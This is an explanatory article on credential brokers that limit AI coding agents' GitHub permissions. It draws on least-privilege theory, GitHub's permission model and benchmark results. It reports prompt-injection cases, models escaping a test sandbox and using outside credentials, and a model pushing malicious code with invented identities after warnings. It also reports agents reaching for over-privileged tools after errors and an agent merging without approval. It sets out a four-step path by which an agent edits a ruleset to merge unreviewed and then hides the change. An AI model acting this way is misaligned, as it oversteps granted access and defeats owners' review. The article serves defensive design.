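# Credential brokers for AI agents: allowing pull requests and withholding repository administration

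## What a credential broker is and what it controls

A credential broker is a service that holds a powerful credential, such as the key to a company's source code, and gives an AI agent only limited use of it. An agent here means a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call outside services. A broker is needed when an agent has to write to a service and the credential that permits the write would also permit serious damage. One example is an agent fixing a bug in code stored on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code.

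Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date-parsing bug in a repository named billing and to propose the fix to the team. A repository is a folder of files together with the history of their changes. The agent first makes a branch, a parallel version of the repository that it can edit without changing the main one. It changes two files, runs the tests and saves the result as a commit, which is a recorded snapshot with a short message. All of this can happen on the agent's own machine. The agent then pushes the commit, which means uploading it to GitHub. This is the first step that requires GitHub's permission to write.

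Next the agent opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Colleagues review the changed lines and ask for corrections, and the agent can push further commits to make them. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the branch into the default branch, usually named main. Nothing on the agent's branch reaches the default branch before that merge, which is why GitHub describes a branch as a safe place to work. Some repositories require an approving review before anyone can merge. In repositories that don't, only the limits on who can merge protect the default branch from unreviewed changes.

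The agent should be able to push to its own branch and open a pull request, but not merge, change the repository's review rules, or delete the repository.

A push can also start workflows, which are programs that GitHub runs when certain events occur, such as a push or a new pull request. Teams use them to run tests and deploy software. Each workflow is defined in an ordinary file in the repository, and according to GitHub's *Workflows*, each run uses the version of that file in the commit or branch that triggered it. Some events start a workflow only if the file also exists on the default branch. For other events, an agent that can edit workflow files on its own branch can change what GitHub runs before a colleague reviews the change.

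### Tokens, scopes and bearer credentials

GitHub accepts a push or a pull request only from a party that proves it may make one, usually by sending a token, which is a string of characters, with the request. Most tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for presenting such tokens to web services, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in every way that any other possessor can. The holder does not have to prove control of a cryptographic key.

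This matters for an agent because its token has to be stored somewhere, perhaps in a configuration file, an environment variable or the text the model is reading. Any other program that can read the token there can copy it and use it from another machine. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to route requests to AI providers. The attackers put a credential stealer in LiteLLM's published packages, and it collected keys, passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that ran them. According to Hartman, the attack affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

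An attacker can misuse an agent's token without stealing it, through prompt injection. This is text in material the agent reads, such as a bug report or a web page, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The agent then uses its own valid credential for the attacker's purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the credential is a static key, the service cannot tell the injected call from a legitimate one.

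In both cases, the token's scope, a named set of operations that the token allows, limits the damage. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, the server refuses a request that needs more than that with the error "insufficient_scope". According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a scope can limit a token's access but never extend it beyond what the user already has.

Scopes are also rather coarse. An application that connects to GitHub through OAuth, the scheme that lets a program act on a user's account without the password, cannot request read-only access to source code, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. Finer scopes would fix that, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope still names only a kind of action, not its object or amount, so it can permit "transfer" but not "transfer $100 to Bob". In the billing example, a scope that lets the agent open the pull request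 with the date fix also lets it open others, and GitHub's servers treat every use within the scope as equally legitimate.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning that they are always available, are easy to copy and allow far more access than the job requires.

### Three ways to give the agent access

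The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the developer's own token. If the agent runs in the developer's terminal, the token is probably already there. GitHub's older "classic" personal access tokens can reach every repository their owner can, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. If a developer administers forty repositories and the token carries the deletion scope, the agent can delete all forty, even if its task is only to fix a date-parsing bug. The token also belongs to the developer's account, so GitHub has no separate identity to attribute the agent's work to.

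A second arrangement gives the agent a narrow token of its own. GitHub offers "fine-grained" personal tokens, which their owner can restrict to selected repositories and specific permissions. It also lets an organisation register an app, which starts with no permissions, and issues short-lived installation tokens to that app. According to GitHub, what an installation token can do depends only on the permissions granted to the app, not on those of any user. This arrangement is a large improvement and may be most of what many teams need. But the agent still holds a bearer credential, so anyone who steals the token can use it while it is valid. During that time, the agent can also use every permission in the token, on any object it covers, any number of times.

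Alternatively, the agent holds no GitHub token and sends its request to an intermediary, which checks the request, adds the real credential and forwards it. Hartman rates this as the strongest isolation, but notes that it adds a network hop and that the intermediary has to handle the request format of every service behind it. His design therefore uses short-lived tokens by default and keeps the intermediary for services that cannot support them safely.

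Hiding the credential from the agent stops the agent from leaking it, but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the intermediary forwards every request the agent sends, the agent can delete the repository without ever seeing the credential. Someone has to write separate rules for which requests to allow.

### The four tasks of a broker

A credential broker is a service outside the agent's environment that identifies the agent, decides on its request, supplies limited authority and records what happened. Surapani and colleagues argue that these tasks belong outside the model because a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, and the system around the model still has to establish who is asking and whether the action is allowed. They assume that models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that they are malicious.

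Hartman describes the fullest version of such a service in a draft he submitted individually to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it had an expiry date of 30 September 2026, but it is still a useful description of the service's parts. The billing agent can serve as an example of how they work.

The broker first identifies the agent. Each agent session receives its own certificate, valid for an hour by default, so the broker can distinguish the billing agent from another agent that works for the same developer. The broker then checks the agent, the repository and the requested action, such as opening a pull request, against rules that an administrator wrote beforehand. A request to delete the billing repository fails at this step. If the rules allow the request, the broker either issues a short-lived token with a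 narrow scope or makes the call itself. Finally, it records who made the request, what they requested, the decision and how long the authority lasts. Hartman makes this record mandatory, so the broker issues nothing when the log is unavailable.

Other designs divide the work differently but keep the same tasks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a working broker, tested against attacks, that gives each authenticated agent a narrowed token bound to that agent's identity, so a copy is useless to anyone who lacks the identity. The broker also checks every tool call without relying on the model and records it in a log that exposes tampering. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the idea to cloud infrastructure, where agents hold no standing credentials and the broker logs each decision and each attempted change. The workplace platform Glean offers a commercial version. According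 to its *GitHub App* documentation, Glean automatically signs a short-lived installation token when an agent calls GitHub. The agent can read data from the repositories where the app is installed, and Glean denies calls to other parts of GitHub's interface.

### Vaults and sandboxes

Companies that run agents often own two other protections already, and either can pass for a broker at first glance.

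A secrets vault stores credentials in encrypted form and supplies them to programs that are entitled to them. *AI Identity* (2026) gives the example of HashiCorp Vault, a widely used product whose version 1.21 lets an agent with a recognised identity use that identity to retrieve secrets directly. This means nobody has to leave a master password in the agent's files. But once the agent has retrieved a GitHub token, it can use every scope attached to that token. The vault identifies the agent and may well log the retrieval, but does not check what the agent later does with the token, such as opening a pull request.

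Terminology is not settled, which makes product descriptions hard to compare. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses "credential vault" for stores that keep tokens away from the agent, which is closer to one component of a broker. In Hartman's design, a vault sits behind the broker, and the agent has no network route to it and no permission to read from it. Someone judging a product can ignore the name and check whether the agent receives the stored credential, a more limited one, or only the service's answer after a request.

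A sandbox can restrict which files an agent reads, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. It is the right protection against an agent that wipes a disk, but it does much less to protect a GitHub repository. The billing agent has to reach GitHub's programming interface to open its pull request, and requests to delete a repository go to the same address, so a sandbox that only filters addresses must allow both or block both. It also can't stop an attacker who has copied the token from using it on a computer outside the sandbox.

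Research on coding agents treats sandboxing and credential control as separate problems and has given much less attention to credentials. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, has a separate category for how agents get limited and revocable credentials, and found only two papers for it. In practice, a broker also needs a sandbox, because an agent that finds a credential elsewhere can bypass the broker unless network rules block direct access to the service.

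### Measuring what a grant allows

To judge a broker, one has to be able to state how much authority it gives out. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, supplies a definition that works for any service with published scopes. For each scope s, let M(s) be the set of operations that the service allows to a holder of s. For a set of scopes F, the footprint is the union of those sets:

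A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every s in F

If T is the set of operations the task needs, the grant is sufficient when A(F) contains all of T. The excess authority is A(F) \ T, the operations the grant allows but the task does not need. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the authority its task requires, so the grant should be sufficient and its excess as small as the service permits.

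Take two of GitHub's OAuth scopes, with the long list of operations under the first cut down to five:

- M(repo) = {push commits, open a pull request, merge a pull request, change collaborators, change webhooks}
- M(delete_repo) = {delete the repository}
- T = {push commits, open a pull request}

Collaborators are the people invited to work on a repository, and webhooks are the addresses that GitHub notifies about events in it. With F = {repo, delete_repo}, the footprint has six operations, the task needs two, and the excess is four. Dropping delete_repo removes the worst of the four without affecting the task. Merging, managing collaborators and managing webhooks remain, because the scope that allows the push also allows them. On a private repository, no choice of GitHub's OAuth scopes allows the push without them, so the broker has to use a finer kind of permission or check the requests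 itself.

Xu counts kinds of operation, so a token for one repository has the same footprint as a token for forty. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the resource in its definition of a permission, which suits a broker better. Under that definition, the developer with forty repositories holds 6 × 40 = 240 permissions through those two scopes, and the bug fix needs two of them.

Unnecessary permissions can also be counted over time. In one worked example, a task has three steps, and each step needs one permission that the others don't. An agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the agent receives each permission only when it needs it but keeps it afterwards, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Withdrawing each permission after its step reduces the total to zero. The agent can finish the task in all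 three cases.

These totals give every permission equal weight, so the right to delete billing counts the same as the right to edit one of its webhooks. A broker's designer therefore has to check which permissions are left over, as well as how many.

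## Why an agent should get only the authority its task needs

An agent that can delete a repository will almost always leave it alone, so it isn't obvious that a spare permission does any harm. The case for removing it rests on three premises:

1. An agent may make a mistake, follow an attacker's instructions or lose its token to a thief.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which this can happen.
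3. Whatever the cause, a credential can do damage only through the operations in its footprint.

If all three hold, removing an operation the task doesn't need leaves the task unaffected and prevents any harm through that operation, even from causes nobody has thought of. A defence against one cause, such as a prompt injection filter, doesn't protect against a stolen token.

The third premise needs care because a credential that can change permissions can enlarge its own footprint. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* is the usual source for these ideas, ask whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's current access, whether O'Hara may change the rules for the file, whether O'Hara may change who can change those rules, and so on. Similarly, the footprint of an agent that can manage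 collaborators includes everything a new collaborator could do. The premise also covers only the credential that someone gave the agent, and an agent may find others.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle of least privilege to users as well as programs, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also point out that it makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible. If only one of a company's thirty agents can change collaborators on the billing repository and an unknown collaborator appears, investigators need to read only that agent's log.

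Saltzer and Schroeder also give grounds for the second premise. By 1975 teams had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and each time they found that a user could write a program that reached forbidden information. Saltzer and Schroeder relate the difficulty of preventing this to the "negative quality" of the requirement. A designer can show that a feature works by running it, but can show that a system prevents all unauthorised actions only by ruling out every path to them. Ordinary use doesn't reveal paths the designer has missed, because ordinary users don't try them.

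"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends that a system refuse access by default and list what it permits. Suppose one broker permits only pushing commits and opening pull requests, while another forbids merging and deletion and permits everything else. If neither designer thought about collaborators, the first broker refuses a request to add one and the second allows it. An agent fixing a date-parsing bug never needs to add a collaborator, so nobody notices the gap in the second broker's list. A mistake in the first broker's list tends to show up quickly, when a legitimate request fails.

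Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, somebody should review it to make sure that any trouble this could cause is accounted for or unimportant. So least privilege doesn't prohibit a broad grant, but whoever wants one should have to explain why.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with its own authority when its code has no obvious bug and nobody has broken into it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the engineers allowed it to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named a file in SYSX that held the company's billing information. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler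 did, and it overwrote the file.

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He rejects the idea of having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because the SYSX directory held other sensitive files and would hold new ones later. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler access to that directory.

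A coding agent is in much the same position because it acts with a developer's authority while reading bug reports that anyone can write. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The paper notes that a token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

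Narrowing the compiler's authority would have solved only part of Hardy's problem. If the compiler had been able to write only to its statistics file, the billing information would have survived, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics by naming that file for the debugging output. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. If an agent has no similar safeguard, an attacker can still misdirect the narrow authority it needs for its work, for example by getting it to propose harmful code.

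### Expected loss with and without administrative permissions

The previous example counted excess permissions as if they were all equally bad. To weight them, take each operation that a grant allows, multiply the chance of its misuse by the damage it would do, and add up the results:

L(F) = Σ p(o) × d(o), taken over every operation o in A(F)

The table applies this to the six operations from the earlier example. All the numbers are invented. The chances are per task, and the damage from deletion is estimated for a team with no backup.

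| Operation | Chance of misuse | Damage | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push commits | 1 in 100 | $50 | $0.50 |
| Open a pull request | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Merge a pull request | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5.00 |
| Change webhooks | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2.00 |
| Change collaborators | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10.00 |
| Delete the repository | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000,000 | $50.00 |
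| Total | | | $67.70 |

Changing collaborators and deleting the repository are administrative operations. Removing the agent's authority to do either reduces the expected loss from $67.70 to $7.70. Removing its authority over merging and webhooks as well reduces it to $0.70, about a hundredth of the original, and the agent can still propose its fix.

Deletion is the least likely misuse in the table, a thousand times less likely than a bad push, yet it accounts for almost three quarters of the total expected loss because nobody can undo it. If the team had a backup that reduced the damage to $20,000, the expected loss from deletion would fall to $0.20, less than the expected loss from merging. Without a backup, deletion would still make up half of the total even if its chance were only about 1 in 280,000.

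A team cannot measure a chance that small by watching an agent work. Suppose the team has run 10,000 tasks without a wrongful deletion. By the usual statistical rule, at 95% confidence, the true chance could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would put the expected loss from deletion at $1,500 per task. The team may therefore learn very little about this risk from years of good behaviour, but it does not need to estimate the risk if it removes the agent's permission to delete.

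The sum is a simplification because it treats the operations as independent, although someone who misuses the right to add collaborators can go on to merge code, and no one can make a bad merge into a deleted repository. The sum also isn't enough to decide whether to allow pushes and pull requests, because removing those would lose the value of the bug fix, whereas removing operations the task doesn't need would not.

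### Agents use more authority than they need

If agents reliably chose the least powerful way of doing a job, the chances in the table might be tiny for anything except theft. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. The benchmark has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including coding, databases and healthcare. In each scenario, an agent receives a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with greater privileges. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needs the greater privileges.

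One task is to change an employee's manager in a company's records. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools bypasses the checks by writing directly to the employee database. The simulated ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a server being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a failure if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

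Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the coding scenarios the rates ranged from 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors accounted for much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models and ran a version without errors on the three smallest. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, and moved to one too early in 56.6% of scenarios with them.

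The benchmark's measure probably understates the problem. It excludes any use of a powerful tool after an agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though in the rerun each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 failed in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

The tools are simulated, and the scenarios are built so that a powerful tool always provides an easy way around the problem. The rates therefore can't be used as probabilities in an expected-loss calculation. They do show that a model may try to use extra authority during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved, because of something as common as a server error.

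### Credentials that agents find

An agent may also use authority that nobody meant to give it. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Agents seldom have to choose between escaping and failing in real work, so the rates there are likely to be lower. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

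An agent can therefore do whatever any credential within its reach allows, such as a developer's token in a file on the same machine. Such files are common. Hush Security examined about 82,000 public files on GitHub that configure connections under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to find and call tools. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12% of the places for a credential contained the credential itself. The rest contained things such as placeholders or references to a secrets manager.

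Of the exposed credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the exposed credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. A credential deleted from a file can still be exposed, because Git keeps earlier versions. Hush checked the histories of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found 243 in which someone had removed a credential from the current version but left it in an earlier one.

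Hush never tried to log in with any of the credentials, so some may no longer work. More than half had no format that identifies their issuer, so Hush had to judge those by clues such as length and randomness. GitHub's search omits forks and limits the results of each query, so Hush treats its counts as a minimum. People who publish their passwords are probably not typical in how they choose permissions, so the 53% may be too high for companies that keep their configuration private.

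Excess authority is common even among careful developers, since few people go back to remove a permission that isn't causing trouble. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis, which found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

### Three objections

Many developers will object that narrow grants make tasks fail, because an agent often can't tell at the start what it will need. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, give the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise a repository's open issues. Its next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. If the agent has to ask for each extension, the developer gets a stream of prompts. One vendor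 found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such prompts. That figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but people who approve nearly every prompt may well stop reading them. A broad grant that someone has thought about could then be safer than a narrow one that is extended without thought. The benchmark results also point to another risk. If errors push agents towards more powerful tools, refusals might push them to look for other credentials.

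This is a good argument against grants so tight that they interrupt ordinary work, and some tasks don't have a single smallest grant. But the argument only applies to permissions that the task might turn out to need. Fixing a date-parsing bug might require reading a second repository, but it won't require deleting the first, so withholding permission to delete won't cause extra prompts. Under the elastic scheme, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum that the owner has set in advance. Some operations, such as deleting a repository, are forbidden whatever the agent requests. The scheme is a proposal, and how well it works in practice is an open question, but an owner can withhold administrative permissions without adopting the rest of it.

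A second objection is that better training will make limits on an agent's authority unnecessary. The fall from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is large. Training aimed directly at the problem also helps somewhat. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer less powerful tools, its failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. If such progress continues, a company might reasonably ask why it should keep elaborate permissions for a model that doesn't abuse them.

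Training a model doesn't protect against a stolen token, which a thief can use without the model. A model trained to behave better in one respect may also behave worse in another. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method for training agents to refuse harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A company may also replace the model behind its agent several times while the agent's permissions stay the same. In the invented example, training that made wrongful deletion ten times rarer would still leave an expected loss of $5 per task from deletion, seven times the expected loss from the two operations the agent needs.

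A restrained model can also give up too early. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and stopped, when a second attempt would have succeeded. An agent with no dangerous permissions can safely be more persistent.

The simplest alternative is to tell the agent what not to do, and the evidence for this is surprisingly good. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a short instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level before going higher. Qwen3.5-397B's rate of moving too early to a powerful tool fell from 38.4% to 9.9%. When they also labelled each tool with its privilege level, the rate fell to 2.9%, and the share of tasks the model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. With both the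 instruction and the labels, GPT-5.2 didn't move too early in any of the 544 scenarios.

Even with both aids, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did in 2.4%. No one in these tests was trying to mislead the models. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent can contradict its instructions or falsify the labels, which is why Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

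A model may also understand a warning and carry on. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the possible harm before going ahead. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses with its generally released models, so this isn't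 how a commercial agent would usually behave. But the instruction "do not delete the repository" works only if the model obeys it, while a token without the deletion permission can't be used to delete the repository even if the model tries.

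## What each GitHub permission lets an agent do

To withhold a dangerous operation from an agent, a broker's designer has to know which permission allows it. Each of GitHub's fine-grained permissions has a name, such as "Contents", and a level, usually read or write. According to GitHub, write access always includes read access. A token's permissions apply to every repository it covers, so a token can't have write access to one repository and read-only access to another.

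Programs use GitHub through an interface that has a separate endpoint, or address, for each operation. GitHub's documentation lists the permission each endpoint requires, and the table lists those permissions for operations on the billing repository. A ruleset is a set of conditions that GitHub itself enforces on a branch, such as a required review before merging. A repository's visibility determines whether outsiders can see it.

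| Operation | Permission required | Does the bug fix need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | "Contents" read | Yes |
| Push a branch | "Contents" write | Yes |
| Open a pull request | "Pull requests" write | Yes |
| Comment on a pull request | "Pull requests" write or "Issues" write | Yes, to answer reviewers |
| Review a pull request | "Pull requests" write | No |
| Merge a pull request | "Contents" write | No |
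| Edit a workflow file | "Workflows" write and "Contents" write | No |
| Change a ruleset | "Administration" write | No |
| Add a collaborator | "Administration" write | No |
| Change visibility | "Administration" write | No |
| Delete the repository | "Administration" write | No |

The entries for opening and merging come from GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, the rulesets entry from *REST API endpoints for rules*, and the collaborators entry from *REST API endpoints for collaborators*.

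The billing agent needs write access to "Contents" and "Pull requests". Those two permissions allow the first six operations in the table, and GitHub rejects the other five. The six include reviewing and merging, which the agent doesn't need for the bug fix.

The table doesn't list everything each permission allows. For example, "Contents" write also lets an agent send GitHub a custom event, which starts any workflow set up to respond to it. GitHub publishes a list of the endpoints that each permission opens, and its response to a request includes a header listing the permissions the endpoint accepts. For GraphQL, its second interface, GitHub advises developers to test whether an app has the permissions it needs. A broker's designer should also check that the merge the token shouldn't allow also fails through GraphQL.

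### Workflow files

GitHub (2020) introduced a separate permission that lets apps edit workflow files, which define what GitHub runs. Without it, an agent can push changes to ordinary code but not to those files.

This separation matters because workflows often have access to other credentials. GitHub suggests that developers who use a personal token in a script store the token as a secret and run the script in a workflow. If the billing repository holds such a secret, an agent that can add a workflow file to its own branch may be able to make GitHub run a program that uses the token. The agent would then have the token's authority, which could be far greater than its own.

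Withholding "Workflows" may also prevent some merges. Aviator, whose app merges pull requests automatically, requests this permission. According to its *GitHub App permissions*, merging a pull request that changes workflow files may fail without it. However, an agent without the permission can still get its code to run on GitHub by rewriting a test, if an existing workflow runs the repository's tests after each push.

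### Why a token that can push can also merge

An agent needs write access to "Pull requests" to open a pull request and write access to "Contents" to push the branch. Write access to "Contents" also lets it merge, so no set of GitHub permissions on a single repository lets an agent push a branch and open a pull request but not merge it.

This still holds in the version of the interface dated 10 March 2026. GitHub's documentation for that version also describes a newer endpoint that merges in the background and also requires "Contents" write. A single request to that endpoint can merge several pull requests in a stack, where each builds on the one before. GitHub's list of fine-grained permissions has no entry for merging alone. The closest name is "Merge queues", but using the new endpoint to add a pull request to a merge queue also requires "Contents" write.

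"Contents" write covers both merging and pushing, which is reasonable because both add commits to a branch. Unless a ruleset prevents it, a token with this permission can push straight to main without a pull request. GitHub offers a token template called "Update code and open a pull request", whose description begins "Write code and push it to main!" The template also includes "Workflows" write, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed. A developer who chose this template for the billing agent because of its name would give the agent more access than the name suggests.

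A separate "Merge" permission would not be enough to protect main. GitHub would also have to let a token's owner choose which branches the token can push to, and its permissions have no such setting. GitHub does sometimes split a permission. In January 2026 it moved the interface for artifact metadata (information about the files a build produces) out of "Contents", and developers had until 3 February to switch, according to GitHub's *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available* (2026). That change separated one kind of data from another, whereas merging and pushing are two ways of changing the same branch.

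In the expected-loss example, which uses invented figures, replacing the old OAuth scopes with the two fine-grained permissions that the billing agent needs cuts the expected loss from $67.70 to $5.70 per task. Merging accounts for $5.00 of the remaining loss. The agent doesn't need to merge, but GitHub doesn't let the team remove that ability.

In GitHub community discussion 182732, a user reports that an agent merged a pull request after an ambiguous remark. The agent's users first blamed the "Pull requests" permission, an easy mistake because the name sounds as if it covers merging. They then corrected themselves and built a filter to stop the agent from merging. One report can't show how often agents do this, but their final explanation matches GitHub's documentation, and the same could happen to any team that grants both permissions and relies on the agent to wait for approval.

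A push can even lead to a merge that the agent never requested. GitHub's auto-merge feature merges a pull request as soon as it meets all the requirements. According to GitHub's *Updated pull request auto-merge behavior for users without write access* (2021), GitHub turns auto-merge off when someone without write access pushes new changes. The billing agent has write access, so if it pushes another commit after a colleague turns on auto-merge for the date fix, auto-merge stays on and GitHub may merge a commit the colleague never saw. A filter that only blocks requests to merge would not prevent this, but a ruleset that cancels earlier approvals after each push can.

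### What "Administration" covers

"Administration" write covers much more than the four operations in the table. According to GitHub, an agent with this permission can rename or archive the repository, change the default branch, disable pull requests, and turn off scanning for leaked passwords and keys. It can also remove collaborators or change their level of access. When an existing collaborator's level changes, GitHub returns only a success code.

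The permission also has a read level, so an agent that only reports on a repository's settings doesn't need authority to change them.

Some of these operations can do lasting damage by themselves. If an agent makes the billing repository public, anyone can copy the code, and making the repository private again doesn't retrieve the copies. But "Administration" differs from the other permissions mainly because its holder can change the limits on them. An agent with "Contents" write can change code only as far as the rulesets allow, unless it also has "Administration" write, which lets it change the rulesets. This is the same problem as with Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara.

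Suppose the billing repository has a ruleset that requires one approving review before anyone merges into main, and the agent has "Contents", "Pull requests" and "Administration" write. An unreviewed merge takes four steps:

1. The agent opens a pull request and tries to merge it. GitHub refuses because nobody has approved it.
2. The agent edits the ruleset. It could reduce the required number of approvals to zero, add itself to the list of those who may bypass the rules, or switch the ruleset off.
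3. The agent tries again, and GitHub accepts the merge because the pull request now meets every rule in force.
4. The agent restores the original ruleset, so a colleague who looks at the settings the next day finds nothing unusual.

GitHub's servers work correctly at every step, and each request is within the agent's permissions. Even without hostile intent, an agent that treats a failed merge as an obstacle might edit the ruleset, for the same reason that agents in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools after an error. It can find the rules that blocked the merge without "Administration", because listing a branch's rules requires only "Metadata" read. GitHub gives that permission automatically to any app with a permission that requires access to a repository.

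Removing the "Administration" permission breaks the chain at the second step. Removing "Contents" while leaving "Administration" might not break it, because the agent could add a collaborator to do the merging, and the endpoint for adding collaborators grants push access by default.

A collaborator whom the agent adds using a short-lived token with "Administration" write can also keep access long after the token expires. If the collaborator is an administrator, they may be able to install an app with permissions of its own. Until late 2025, any administrator of a repository, even one from outside the organisation, could install apps that asked only for repository permissions. GitHub (2025) then added a setting that lets an organisation's owners restrict such installations to themselves.

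Organisation owners can also limit what repository administrators can do. They can stop members from deleting repositories or changing their visibility, and they can set rulesets for the whole organisation. A token with only repository permissions can't edit those rulesets. These settings are a useful second barrier, but they have gaps. If an organisation's ruleset protects the branch named main, an agent with "Administration" write could make its own branch the default instead. GitHub says the deletion restriction applies to members, so a team that relies on it should test whether it stops an app too.

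GitHub calls "Administration" a high-level permission and suggests that app makers who need it explain why on their homepage. Polar, which helps developers raise money for their projects, removed this "sensitive permission" from its main app, including existing installations. According to Polar's *Reducing required permissions of our main GitHub App*, the company still needs it for one feature, which gives subscribers access to private repositories.

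GitHub has split "Repository creation" off from "Administration", so an app that only has to create repositories can request that permission without getting other administrative powers over existing ones. This would suit an agent that sets up a new repository for each project. The app automatically gets access to every repository it creates, so a broker should still limit each token to the repository that the task concerns.

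No similar permission exists for the other parts. An agent that invites new colleagues to a repository needs "Administration" write, which also lets it delete the repository. GitHub's older scopes do separate deletion from changes to collaborators. For such an agent, a broker has to hold the permission itself and check each request.

### Types of token

How much authority a permission gives also depends on the type of token that carries it. GitHub has four types that a coding agent might use.

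| Token | Whose access it uses | Repositories it covers | What it can do there | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The user's | All that the user can access | Broad scopes | When the user chooses, or never |
| Fine-grained personal token | The user's | Those the user selects, under one owner | Fine-grained permissions | When the user chooses (30 days by default), or never |
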